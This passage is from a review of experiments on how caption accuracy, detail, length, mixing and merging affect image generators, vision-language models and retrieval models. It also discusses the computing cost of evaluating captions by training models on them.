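Changing the captions directly gives a clearer answer than comparing captioners. Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, did this for an older image generator, PixArt-α. They used about 8,000 images that people had described both as a whole and region by region. To add detail, they attached up to three regional descriptions to the main caption. To reduce accuracy, they had a language model introduce errors into a chosen share of the sentences. This gave 20 combinations, and they trained the generator on each. Scores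 for matching the prompt, out of 100, included these:

| Sentences without introduced errors | Main caption only | One added description | Three added descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8 | 27.0 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 28.3 | 31.4 | 32.4 |
| 75% | 29.9 | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| 100% | 32.0 | 33.8 | 34.7 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than detail. Accurate main captions alone did better than inaccurate captions with three times as many nouns. But extra detail helped at every level of accuracy, which one would not expect from Liu and colleagues' results for generation.

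Whether accuracy or detail matters more depends on the starting captions. With main captions that are 75% free of introduced errors, removing the remaining errors raises the score by 2.1 points, while adding one regional description of the same quality raises it by 2.6. The percentages don't measure precision directly, since most of what a "false" sentence said was still true.

None of these studies includes a comparable experiment for image understanding that varies truth and detail separately. Such an experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could take one captioner's output, delete facts from some copies, falsify facts in others, and train the same vision-language model separately on each version.

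### Why different uses favour different captions

Understanding and generation may need different captions because errors and omissions affect them differently. A vision-language model can be asked about any detail of an image, so it benefits from captions that mention many things. An image generator learns to treat a caption as an instruction. If its training data pairs the photograph of the woman in a black shirt with "a red shirt", it learns to draw a black shirt when someone asks for a red one. If the caption leaves out the skirt, the generator only misses a chance to learn about skirts. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't test it.

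The best caption can vary even within image generation. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on different mixtures of short and long captions of the same images. They tested it on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers and colours. GenEval's prompts are short, so the researchers also had a language model expand them into paragraphs.

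| Training captions | Score with short prompts | Score with expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All short | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| All long | 0.17 | 0.73 |

Short captions look far better when the models are tested with the original prompts, but long captions look far better with the expanded prompts. Repeating each short prompt 12 times raised the long-caption model's score from 0.17 to 0.49. The model had evidently learned what the objects look like but did poorly because the prompts were short. Zeng and colleagues chose long captions and automatic prompt expansion, which gave the best result overall. Short captions could be the better choice for a product that can't rewrite its users' prompts.

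Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, found other trade-offs when they changed only the captions. Training on long, detailed captions made generated pictures follow their prompts more closely but look less attractive, and short prompts to these models produced bland pictures that resembled each other. Captions of random lengths gave a better balance. How often captions used gendered terms also strongly influenced the gender of the people in the generated pictures, so whether captioners write "a woman" or "a person" can affect the pictures a model later generates.

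Mixing captioners can help for similar reasons. *MONET* (2026) reports an experiment with four captioners and five generators. Four of the generators were each trained on a different captioner's output, and the fifth on a random mixture. Training only on the most verbose captioner's output was faster, but it made the generator worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Training on the mixture made the generator more robust.

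In retrieval, too, the result depends on the test. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* keeps a model's image encoder fixed and retrains only the part that reads text. When the model had to find the right short caption for a Flickr30K photograph, it ranked that caption first 53.0% of the time, whether it had trained on one generated caption per image or one paragraph. When it had to find descriptions averaging over 100 words, it scored 18.6% after caption training and 65.8% after paragraph training. Before retraining, the model had scored 49.5% on the long descriptions, so training on short captions made it much worse at finding them.

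More captions didn't make up for the missing detail. Training on five generated captions per image instead of one raised the result for short captions from 52.1% to 53.7%, but lowered it for long descriptions from 38.4% to 30.2%. Training on several correct captions of an image can therefore help with one task and hurt another.

Changing only the wording may bring no benefit. In *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning* (2026), a language model rewrote captions that a template had produced from medical records. The new captions were longer and had a richer vocabulary, but they didn't consistently improve the trained models and made some worse. The language model never saw the scans, so it could add no information. The template captions' vocabulary was also closer to the short labels used in the test, which may explain why the template captions sometimes did better.

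### Merging five captions into one

When people mention different things in their captions of the same photograph, a developer can train a model on one caption, on all of them separately, or on a single caption that combines them. Chitale and colleagues compared these options on 29,000 training photographs from Flickr30K. To make the combined captions, they instructed a language model to merge each photograph's five human captions, keeping every detail that didn't conflict with another, adding nothing, and preferring the better-supported or more specific version when captions disagreed.

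Combining captions is safer than combining error labels, because combining labels could turn the red shirt into a black skirt. Merging the black-shirt and red-skirt descriptions gives a true sentence, "A woman in a black shirt and a red skirt is standing in front of a building". But the merging model was given only text, so it couldn't check the captions against the photograph. If one writer made a mistake that no other caption contradicted, the model would keep it under its instructions.

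Chitale and colleagues trained three copies of the vision-language model Molmo-7B-O and tested them alongside the original model. For each of 50 photographs, five annotators ranked the four resulting captions from 1 (best) to 4 by how accurately and naturally they described the most noticeable things in the picture. The table also gives a ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the original human captions. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

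| Training captions | Average rank | Average length | ROUGE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five merged into one | 1.87 | 25 | 0.373 |
| Five separately | 2.64 | 12 | 0.411 |
| One of the five | 2.68 | 12 | 0.403 |
| None | 2.82 | 128 | 0.134 |

The annotators clearly preferred the model trained on merged captions, but its ROUGE score ranked third, behind the other two trained models. Its captions contained more of the words in each human caption, but also many words that weren't in that caption, which lowered its score. When the researchers used the merged captions as references instead, it ranked first.

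Training on all five captions separately brought almost no improvement over training on one. A model that sees five different captions for one photograph may learn to produce a typical caption rather than combine their details. Training this way also requires five times as many examples as training on merged captions.

Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a Kendall's W of 0.487 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The merged-caption model ranked above each alternative in 60% to 65% of direct comparisons, so annotators often preferred a different caption or called a tie.

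Length could also explain some of the preference. The longest captions came last, so the annotators didn't simply reward length, but a 25-token caption has room for details that a 12-token one doesn't. Chitale and colleagues regard the extra length as a natural result of including more information. That is reasonable, but training on the longest of the five human captions might have a similar effect, so merging may not be necessary.

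The merged captions also all came from a single language model, whose style was probably more uniform than the original writers'. This may have made the captions easier to learn from or more natural to read. Having the same model rewrite one human caption without adding anything would separate the effect of its style from the effect of combining details.

The paper's second experiment, on reviews of scientific papers, had a similar result. Thirty researchers ranked generated reviews by how many of the original reviewers' points they covered. The model trained on merged reviews had an average rank of 1.70, and the one trained on separate reviews came last at 2.98, behind the same model without any training (2.51). These rankings show that merging achieved its aim of covering more points, but not whether an author would find the longer reviews more useful.

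### The cost of judging by training

These experiments take a lot of computing. Captioning 1.2 million images with ten captioners means generating about 12 million captions before anyone trains a model. Zeng and colleagues ran over 300 experiments on captions and other design choices, which took more than 700,000 hours of computing on Google's specialised chips, or over 2,000 hours each on average. To limit the computing, they compared captioners on only one of their 12 image collections. Few of its pictures contain text, so they couldn't tell from the comparison which captioner's output would be best for training a generator to write words in a picture.

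Brack and colleagues saved money by starting every run from the same partly trained generator and continuing for four passes over one million images. They argue that their findings should also hold for larger models. But a generator that first learned basic skills from other captions might respond differently to the new ones than a generator trained on them from the start.

They also found that captions based on full-resolution images led to slightly better generators than captions based on smaller copies, but the differences were within the margin of error. Developers can therefore save money by captioning smaller copies, at least for generators of this kind. CaptionQA, the question-answering test by Yang and colleagues, requires no training, but nobody has shown that it would select the same captioners.

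This method can judge only large collections of descriptions, even with unlimited computing power. One false caption among 1.2 million would have no measurable effect on a trained model, but it could mislead a blind person who relies on it to know what is in the photograph.
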